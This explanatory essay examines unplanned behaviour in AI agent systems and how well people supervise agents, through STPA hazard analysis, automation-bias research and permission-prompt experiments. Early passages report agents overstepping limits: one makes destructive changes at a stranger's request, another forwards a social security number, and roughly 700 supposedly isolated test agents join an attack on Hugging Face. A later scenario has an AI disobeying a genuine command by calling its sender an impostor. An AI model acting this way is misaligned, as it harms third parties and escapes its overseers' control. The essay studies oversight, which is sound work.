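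Nobody had designed any part of this chain to end in a public accusation. The outcome depended on a missing tool, a persistent stranger, a routine request from the owner, and another person's agent. Yet an ordinary limit that kept Ash from making destructive changes at a stranger's request would have stopped the chain near the beginning. Other cases in the study involve a single agent, such as one that refused to give out a social security number but forwarded the whole email containing it. Because the participants were looking for weaknesses, the cases show that such failures can happen but not how often they would in normal use.

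Much larger groups of agents can also act together. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone.

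### Is "emergent" just a name for what nobody analysed?

A sceptic could say that people call behaviour emergent when they have not investigated it properly. That criticism is fair for much of what surprises companies. If a search of the code would have shown that the charging code used the currency function, the team in the invented example could have predicted the undercharging before the release, without a simulation.

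The conflict at Überlingen was also foreseeable. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb. Someone who asked what would happen if a controller and TCAS gave opposite instructions could have worked out the danger by simple reasoning.

But behaviour can belong to the whole and still be foreseeable, because the first depends on where the behaviour comes from and the second on what people knew. The undercharging was both emergent in the broad sense and foreseeable, as a traffic jam is. It was not weakly emergent, because the team could have derived it without running the system.

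Some behaviour seems to appear only when the system runs. Kim and colleagues built a statistical model from the features of their groups and tasks. On cases it had not seen, the model picked the best arrangement 87 per cent of the time but explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance. Someone with a description of a new group would know roughly how to organise it, but would still have to run it to learn how well it performed. A better theory might predict more, but that possibility hardly helps a team that has to decide on a release this week.

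People can also foresee a type of behaviour without foreseeing the particular case. It was easy to predict that strangers would try to give Ash orders, though nobody could have predicted that Ash would end up on another agent's list of arrests. The exchange that paused trading in 2010 needed to know only that prices sometimes fall faster than people can respond, not which programs would react to each other that afternoon.

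The distinction also affects who is to blame. If a team could have found a danger only by running the system, it can fairly say it didn't know about the danger, as long as it first ran the system somewhere safe.

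## How can unplanned behaviour of the whole be foreseen and detected?

No team can test its system in every situation in advance. Suppose the invented payment service has ten components and each can be in any of five states. The release tool, for example, might be idle, releasing, paused, restoring an old version or offline. Testing each component in each state takes 10 × 5 = 50 tests. Testing every combination takes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 tests, or 113 days at one test a second. Those tests still wouldn't cover timing or the order of events, and ten events can happen in 3,628,800 different orders.

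A team can choose tests that cover every combination of states for each pair of components. Ten components with five states each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations, which makes 1,125 in all. Every test of the whole system covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. These tests would expose many faults that arise between two components, provided they check for the right result, but they could miss a fault that occurs only when three components are in particular states.

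Some properties of a whole can be determined by testing its parts separately. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of weight, which can be found by weighing the parts of an object and adding the results. They argue that this approach works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and affect each other in ways that an analyst can study one pair at a time.

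Safety often does not meet these conditions. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. On the state's car ferries, the cars moved with the ship while their engines were off, so the devices disabled them all. The ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. The device worked as its designers intended, and a test on land would have found nothing wrong.

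### Accidents as failures of control

In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a controller (a person or a machine) sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a "process model", its picture of what the process is doing and how it will respond.

A wrong process model can cause an accident even if no part breaks. In 2012, a Tupolev aircraft landed in a crosswind in Moscow, so softly that the switches on its wheels did not register the landing. The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' power to slow the aircraft, therefore stayed off. The pilots assumed that the reversers would deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This accelerated the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

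### A hazard analysis of the "release" command

The hazard analysis method based on STAMP is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). It needs only paper and a description of the system, so a team can use it before building anything. The invented team could apply it to the engineer's "release" command as follows:

1. **Losses.** The team lists the outcomes it will not accept. Shops or customers lose money, or shops cannot take payments.
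2. **Hazards.** The team lists states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One is "the service charges something other than the listed price".
3. **Control structure.** The team draws who commands what and what feedback comes back. The engineer commands the release tool, the tool installs the new version on the servers, and the servers report the share of payments that fail.
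4. **Unsafe control actions.** The team asks when each command would create a hazard.
5. **Causal scenarios.** The team asks why each of those unsafe actions might happen.

The fourth step is systematic because STPA recognises only four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Kind of unsafe action | The "release" command in the invented team |
|---|---|
| Not given | A repair for wrong charges is ready, but nobody releases it |
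| Given when unsafe | The engineer releases a change that makes the service charge the wrong amount |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The team corrects both the currency function and the charging code, but releases one before the other |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The release stops halfway, so the price depends on which server handles the payment, or it continues after too many payments have failed |

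The question about order reveals a danger that the yen error alone did not. Customers pay a hundredth of the price if the team releases the corrected currency function first, and a hundred times the price if it releases the corrected charging code first. The two corrections therefore have to reach each server together.

Google has used STPA on its own software since 2020. For the fifth step, it looks for causes in four places: the controller's behaviour, the feedback, the path the command takes, and the process that receives it. Suppose the invented team asks why the engineer might release a change that makes charges wrong. She might know nobody has tested charges but assume the finance department checks them. The feedback might be incomplete because the test report covers only receipts. The coding agent might edit the change after she approves it, so the tool releases a version she never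 saw. Or the correct version might arrive at a server that still has an old currency table.

The yen repair had incomplete feedback. Even without knowing about the old workaround, the team could have found this weakness by asking what feedback would show that the amounts charged were right, because no such feedback existed. Each scenario then leads to a safety requirement. For example, the release tool must reject any version that has changed since the engineer approved it.

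*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) examines a similar decision at Google, whether to roll a faulty service back to its previous version. In one scenario, two teams share night duty and each expects the other to respond. In another, the engineer orders the rollback but lacks permission and doesn't see the error message. A colleague's global stop button can also cancel the rollback, much as the manager's freeze blocked the restoration in the invented team.

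### What the method has found

Klein and colleagues also describe a design for copying road closures from an outside provider to Google Maps. A program compares the provider's latest list with the previous one and sends the map only the differences. If the instruction to close 25th Street gets lost, the program finds the street on both lists at the next comparison and never resends the instruction. The map then keeps showing a closed street as open, even though every component works as designed. The analysts found the flaw by analysing the design, in 26 hours of engineers' work, and suggest that a repair after launch would have taken months.

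Another Google case shows that a system can be in a hazardous state long before it causes harm. One of the company's programs reduces the computing quota of any service that uses less than its share. In 2021, it received wrong figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could stop a mistaken cut, but nobody received notice that a cut was pending. The cut caused a significant outage when it took effect. Engineers had put a lot of work into the formula for setting quotas and much less into the figures it used. Google reports that feedback is often less well understood than commands.

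Google reports that it has found hundreds of scenarios this way and that each analysis took some weeks of engineers' work. Its reports do not show how many of the same problems another method would have found.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every evaluation comparing STPA with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. But Leveson created STPA, and their handbook only refers readers to workshop presentations for evidence. Teikari, who reviewed STPA and three older methods for possible use in nuclear plants, reports more cautiously that STPA found faults in some systems that the others had missed.

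*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to a car's collision avoidance system and found that the two methods gave similar results. In FMEA, analysts consider how each component might fail and work out the consequences. The comparison was qualitative and covered only one system, so it doesn't show that the methods are equally good in general, but it is evidence against the claim that STPA always finds many more problems.

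FMEA also ranks failures. In the version Sulaman and colleagues used, analysts score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiply the three scores. STPA doesn't produce a score, so a team with hundreds of scenarios needs another way to prioritise them. Klein and colleagues, for example, sort possible repairs by effort and impact.

The results of STPA also depend on who draws the diagram. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* warns that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly find different hazards. An analyst can also leave out a connection nobody knows about. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, an analyst would probably have drawn no connections between OpenAI's 1,200 test agents, although the agents exchanged messages.

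### Where AI fits in a control structure

AI can occupy several positions in such a diagram. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) shows the main ones, and each raises a different question for the invented team.

- **AI as the controlled process.** People control an AI system directly, or control a larger process that contains one. The engineer instructs the coding agent in this way. The team should ask whether the agent can alter the feedback she uses to judge it.
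- **AI as the controller.** People set the goals and an automated controller runs the process. If the team replaced its release tool with an agent, it would have to ask whether the agent's picture of the payment service was correct.
- **AI as adviser.** A person controls the process with AI's help. An assistant might advise the manager when to freeze releases, and the team should ask how she would notice bad advice.
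- **Layers and neighbours.** Executives and regulators control the people who control the AI, and separate control systems affect each other. The shops' checkout software is a neighbour of the payment service.

Barrett and colleagues analyse only one of these in detail, a person controlling a running process that contains AI. In their scenarios, one company knows it should shut a system down but depends on it too heavily to do so, and another drops a safety rule after a quiet period because it mistakes good luck for proof that the rule was unnecessary. An AI system might also disobey a genuine command by claiming the sender was an impostor. Barrett and colleagues leave groups of agents for later work, so a team like the invented one would have to extend the list itself.

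They also leave open whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people. They argue that even if nobody could draw an effective control structure for such a system, trying would still be useful because it would show the designers that they should not build it.

Learned behaviour causes a more immediate difficulty. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, explains that the method's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained ones. An analyst can work out when the release tool will act by reading its rule, but she has to run the coding agent many times to see when it acts.

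Gaps in a control structure can be informative too. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* reconstructed a control structure from AI companies' published safety frameworks and related documents, and found a named role that could expand a model's deployment but none that could reduce it. The companies may well have someone who can, but outsiders cannot check.

### What different trials reveal

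Analysis on paper finds dangers that somebody can reason out. To find others, a team has to run the system.

A simulation lets the invented team replay last month's payments through a copy of the service. It could have exposed the undercharging in minutes if the replay had included payments in yen and compared the amounts charged with the prices. But a simulation leaves things out, which can change how people behave. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not show the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary.

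Trials with real operators show how people use the system. The team might send the manager a practice alarm at three in the morning and find that she cannot tell which release it refers to. But she may be more alert than usual if she expects it, and the team can rehearse only a few situations.

In a staged release, a small share of real customers gets the new version first. Real traffic contains combinations that nobody thought to simulate, but a small sample may miss rare ones. If one payment in 1,000 is in yen and the first stage handles 500 payments, the chance of including a yen payment is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Even if one is included, somebody has to be measuring the amounts to detect an error. Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps*, a blog post on software reliability, treats staged releases and automatic rollbacks as ways to reduce risk rather than eliminate it,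 because each deals with only some of the possible problems.

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. It tests only the faults that someone thinks to inject, but it is especially good at finding safeguards that are disabled by the fault they are meant to handle. In 2013, two aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks, although the manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent only once in 10 million flight hours. The aircraft had a system for removing smoke, but the battery fault also shut down the unit that powered it. Disabling the battery on the ground would probably have revealed this. In the invented team, someone could change the price of a test purchase and time how long anyone takes to notice.

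These trials complement each other. The hypothetical team could use the STPA scenarios to decide which faults to inject, first in a simulation and then, if the result is safe, in a small part of the live service. No matter how many trials succeed, it remains unclear how much a period without failures proves.

### Indicators of the whole

Once the service is running, the team needs measurements that don't belong to any one component. The most direct one compares what customers paid, according to the bank, with the prices the shops listed. This would have exposed the undercharging whichever component caused it.

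Other indicators give earlier warning. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* recommends tracking how much agent activity a company monitors, how long people take to act on an alert, how many changes agents produce relative to reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Suppose the invented team's engineer spends eight hours a day on reviews. In January the agents produce 15 changes a day, so she has 32 minutes for each. By June they produce 45, and she has less than 11 minutes. The review has probably become weaker, even though neither she nor the agents have become worse at their work.

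Some of this data, such as a list of agents with extra permissions, would help an attacker. The paper therefore recommends publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

Controls can also weaken together. The same paper uses FRAM, a method for finding dangers in the normal variation of everyday work, to show how this might happen in a company that uses coding agents. People grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything and leave review rules unchanged as the work grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all are made under the same pressures and all reduce safety. Suppose three independent checks each miss 5 per cent of faults. Together they miss 1.25 in 10,000. If each check's miss rate doubles to 10 per cent, the people responsible for that check would see only the doubling, but the three checks together would miss 10 in 10,000, eight times as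 many as before.

Some changes are sudden, as when a company replaces the model behind its agents overnight and its alarms are still set for the old model's behaviour. Others are hard to see because the standard of comparison changes too. As agents write more of the code, tests and documentation, reviewers increasingly judge new work against what agents wrote earlier. The paper derives these patterns from public documents and does not confirm that they occur in practice.

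A team needs a fixed point of comparison to notice gradual change. Suppose the manager's ten-minute response time grows by 5 per cent a month. Each month looks much like the last, but after a year she takes 18 minutes. The team could detect this by comparing her response time with the original figure, or by repeating the same set of planted faults every few months. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits for such deterioration, along with a formal review of safeguards whenever the system changes.

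### Why complete logs are not enough

The invented service might record every payment and still not reveal the error. The log would show that a customer paid 50 yen, which is an ordinary payment. Only someone who also knew that the shop had listed the item at 5,000 yen would see a problem. Manheim and Homewood argue more generally that auditing logs for past errors works only if the auditors can identify what happened.

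More screens may not help people detect unplanned behaviour. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who may have seven agents running at once, each in its own window. The windows do not show how one agent's decision affects another's work. Adomaitis argues that control requires signals good enough to act on, rather than access to every detail.

People can also misread accurate signals. Surfing Complexity's *How incidents can teach us about what's already working well* discusses an incident in which responders misjudged the system's state, which delayed the repair. The post recommends asking how they reached their conclusion, because the answer can reveal what experienced people believe about the system and where those beliefs are wrong.

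### Learning from incidents and near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused a loss but did not. If the invented team's engineer had noticed and corrected the undercharging an hour before the release, the team would have lost nothing. But its tests would still have had the same weakness, and a report of the near miss could have led someone to look for that weakness elsewhere. The near collision of two Japan Airlines jets in 2001 was a similar warning, 17 months before the Überlingen collision.

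Barrett and colleagues, following Leveson, argue that an accident investigation should concentrate on why the organisation designed its controls badly or let them deteriorate. An investigation can easily stop at the event that set off the accident instead. For the yen repair, the team would remove the old workaround and also ask why nobody was responsible for checking charges. It could then add what it learned to its control structure and repeat the analysis.

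People report near misses only if they expect not to be punished for it. In the United States, pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot fine them, instead of to the aviation regulator. Because the number of reports depends partly on people's willingness to report, it is a poor measure of safety. If reports in the invented team rose from five a month to 15, its work might have become more dangerous, or people might have become more willing to report. The team would have to read the reports to find out.

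## How well do people supervise AI agents?

Someone has to notice a near miss before anyone can report it, and companies that run AI agents mostly rely on people to do this. Of 86 deployed agent systems in a survey that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites, 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation. In the invented team, the engineer does this work by reading the agents' changes and approving their commands. Psychologists have studied similar work since the 1940s, with discouraging results.

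### Why reliable machines are hard to watch

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer for two hours as it moved around a blank dial in equal steps, and to press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

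*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automating an industrial process can add to the operator's problems. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, but an operator who rarely does the work by hand loses that skill. If the company installed the machine because it decides better or faster than a person, the operator also has no good way to check its decisions as they happen. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), Bainbridge's first irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes.

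In their second hour of watching, Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the double steps they were meant to detect. Bainbridge therefore overstates the problem when she cites him and calls it impossible to keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when little happens on it, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020). Still, a supervisor who misses a quarter of the dangerous events is a weak safeguard.

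People can miss an automatic system's failures when they are busy as well as when they are bored. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do flight tasks on a computer while an automatic system monitored the simulated engines and occasionally missed a fault. People noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. People who had nothing else to do noticed nearly all of them. Busy people apparently stop checking a machine when they have had no recent reason to check it, which researchers call automation complacency.

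Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on its lack of warnings, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. People with an automatic aid responded to 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while people without the aid responded to 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted accurate instruments, people followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

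Some of this neglect is reasonable. If an agent makes one serious mistake in 1,000 actions and the engineer needs a minute to check each action, she spends nearly 17 hours for every mistake she finds. That is too long to spend catching a misspelt receipt, though easily reasonable for an emptied database, and she may not know which she is looking at until she has checked.

### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

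Coding agents commonly ask the user to approve or refuse a command before they run it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well this works. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

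The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic's classifier, the model that checks its agent's actions, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that it had allowed. The other figures follow from these:

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
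| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. The classifier would have stopped 937 of these alone, so the testers would have added only 6, or about half a percentage point. The testers stopped 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier also stopped, but only 5 per cent of those it let through (6 of 116). The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch as well.

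Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The fall resembles the decline Mackworth found, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more of the fastest clickers.

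Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison. The testers worked in a special environment rather than on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, and engineers might be more careful with their own servers. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may also take more care than usual. The post doesn't give the share of safe commands that the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The gap is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it, but 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of how well engineers protect their own work.

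Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. From May to June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in which the classifier decided. But users chose their own mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and one in 100 automatic ones, serious harm would occur in about 6 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 24 of every 100,000 automatic ones, so manual mode would be safer. The true flagging rates might instead widen the gap in the classifier's favour.

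### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 3 per cent of its permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. This suggests that people are still willing to disagree with an agent when they understand what it is asking. The percentages do not measure how accurately users judge these requests and plans, because most commands are probably harmless and deserve approval, and a user may reject a sound plan if she prefers another.

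Users can usually compare an agent's plan with what they want, but a command often doesn't show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

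In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking permission. This seems to be common. Anthropic says that 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62 per cent of users have used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Without an automatic check, many users would therefore realistically have no check at all.

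### What experienced users do differently

A study of millions of interactions that Anthropic published in February 2026 gives a more favourable picture of people who stop approving each step. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with experience of about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

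Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. Users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, notes that the default settings require approval for each action, so part of the trend may simply be users adjusting the product to their preferences.

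More interruptions do not necessarily mean better supervision. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. The interruption rate also does not show how many mistakes people let through. People were less involved in harder work. Among agents' tool calls through Anthropic's programming interface, 87 per cent of those in simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67 per cent in complex tasks.

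On complex tasks, the agent paused to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. These pauses help when the agent recognises that it is unsure. The invented team's coding agent had no doubts about the yen repair, so it would not have asked.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who review code written by agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28 per cent fewer comments on particular lines. They might have learned that the agents were reliable, rushed because of a growing backlog, or fallen into a habit of approving. The paper favours habit because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. It argues that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely.

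That argument is not conclusive, because a sensible reviewer also spends less time on a source that has rarely been wrong, and the paper concedes that it cannot fully rule out this kind of earned trust. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) likewise found signs of habituation in reviewers' behavior, but no decline in the language of their comments. Approval rates changed steadily rather than suddenly, so a team that waits for an abrupt drop in review quality may never see one.

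### How people check and still miss the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether inattention is the main problem by watching 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them despite a fault in the other two. The researchers told all participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

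People fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Yet in 65 of the 71 cases, they had done some checking beyond what the study required.

The problem was which checks people chose to run. One task asked for a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and a test with a cancelled charge would not. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Across all the silent faults, people produced evidence that could expose the fault in 35 cases. In five of those they looked at the evidence but did not see what it meant, and in four more they recognised the fault but failed to repair it.

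People spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. When they fixed the fault, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent faults and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using agents had no measurable effect.

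After the first three tasks, the participants saw how well their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51 per cent of silent faults, up from 28 per cent. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but the checks they did were better targeted. This is encouraging, but practice may account for some of the gain.

A visible failure also seemed to make people briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. The study's tasks were also much smaller than ordinary software work, and success rates ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the fault.

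In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three small studies, each with 12 people, the last of which tested whether a clearer display improves supervision. They started with an agent that works in a web browser and lists every step it takes. When people used it to compare annual passes for an aquarium with daily tickets, 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In another task, one participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping basket, although the basket held two.

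The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people who used the old display. In the earlier studies, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A neat account of the yen repair could have reassured the invented team's engineer in the same way.

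### Are people and AI better together?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. For example, an engineer might find 70 per cent of faults alone, a program 80 per cent, and the engineer with the program's advice 76 per cent. The advice helps her, but the program alone would find more. The combination tended to beat both when the person was the better of the two, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse.

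Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before companies used agents widely, and many tested systems that only gave advice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite later studies in which people and agents together outperformed agents alone. Both results can be true, because an agent with human help can outperform the same agent without it and still do worse than a capable person.

How a team combines the two judgements also affects how many commands it stops. In Anthropic's experiment, letting either the tester or the classifier veto a command would have stopped 943 commands, while requiring both to object would have stopped 137.

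In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. One group decided on every action and blocked 60 per cent of those seven. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. People in that group blocked 54 per cent of the seven.

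The model alone could have blocked all seven by refusing every action it referred to a person, but it would also have blocked three of the 11 actions that the task needed. When people decided, nearly all the needed actions and almost half of the others went ahead. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the unneeded actions could do, which might be a $25 charge for an unwanted lounge pass or an emptied database that could put the company out of business.

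A third group wrote standing rules first, but mostly chose "ask me" and then approved so much that it blocked only about 40 per cent. The study has one author. Some of the third group joined later without random assignment, so the comparison with that group is less secure.

Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but one likely reason is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's study went too far, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Anthropic's testers had to recognise a single bad command in a long run of ordinary ones, which is much more like watching Mackworth's dial.

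### How many agents can one person supervise?

Researchers who study robots have a formula for this. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, meaning how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to deal with it. The number of robots that one person can run at once, called the fan-out, is:

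fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each coding agent in the invented team works for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the engineer's time. While one agent works, she can attend to 20 / 4 = 5 others, so she can run six in total.

That number is an upper limit, because with six agents she has no spare time and they must need her at even intervals. If both times vary randomly around their averages, as a standard queueing model assumes, each agent waits nearly 6 minutes on average before she gets to it, so the six agents do the work of just under five.

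She may also need time to remember what an agent was doing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that predictions of how many drones one operator can control must include such delays. In their simulation, including them cut the predicted number by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. If the engineer needs one minute to reorient herself before each 4-minute interaction, she can run 20 / 5 + 1 = 5 agents. If she needs four minutes, the result is 3.5, so she can run three.

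Neglect time is hard to measure for AI agents. *Fan-out* distinguishes neglect time from activity time, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. A robot may be able to keep working for longer than anyone would want to leave it unattended. A coding agent can edit code for three hours without asking a question, but if it misunderstood the task in the first ten minutes, the engineer should have checked on it much sooner.

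Careful checking also lengthens the interaction. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes when they missed a fault and 10.8 minutes when they fixed one. If the engineer spent 5.8 minutes on each review, the formula would give her four agents, but at 10.8 minutes it would give her only two. This is a rough illustration, because the experiment's times covered whole tasks. A manager who sets the number of agents by how quickly the engineer clears her queue may therefore leave her too little time to find faults.

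The choice of agent also affects how much human review is needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would not have known that one needed about a third more review.

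### Is human oversight a fallacy?

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh describe a mistaken belief that putting a person in the loop is enough to make an agent safe. They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Developers tend to supply pause buttons and approval prompts, partly because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

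Their main evidence comes from a laboratory that tests agents on biological data. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all, and that fly happened to be close to the group's average. The answer fell within the permitted error, so anyone who checked only the result would have passed it.

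Reading everything is seldom practical either. Passi and Singh cite five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A researcher in the laboratory had a better way to check a different task. He plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions when the fly walks, so he could see at a glance if something had gone badly wrong. But the graph can still look plausible when the labels are off by one video frame.

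Passi and Singh expect that agents will always need human oversight, and they want developers and employers to share the work of making it possible. They recommend, among other things, letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and giving supervisors enough time, training and authority. They draw on fieldwork rather than a trial of these changes, so their evidence for the problems is stronger than their evidence that the changes would help.

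Redesigning the supervisor's task starts with asking her fewer questions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending every action to a reviewer who gets tired can be less safe than sending her only some. Suppose the invented team's agents take 500 actions a day, five of them dangerous. If the engineer reviews all 500 and tiredness leaves her stopping only one dangerous action in ten, she stops one every two days. If a filter sends her only 20 actions, including four of the dangerous ones, and she stops three-quarters of those four, she stops three a day. The team is safer even though the filter lets one dangerous action through unseen. Sending her one action a day would be too few, because she could then stop at most one dangerous action.

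An agent should ask its supervisor only questions the supervisor can answer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they begin, and that developers make mistakes reversible so that nobody has to catch them all in advance. It also recommends that managers count supervision as work. Most of the developers in its study found supervising agents demanding even when their total workload had fallen. Only 20 per cent of the developers kept or audited records of what the agents did.

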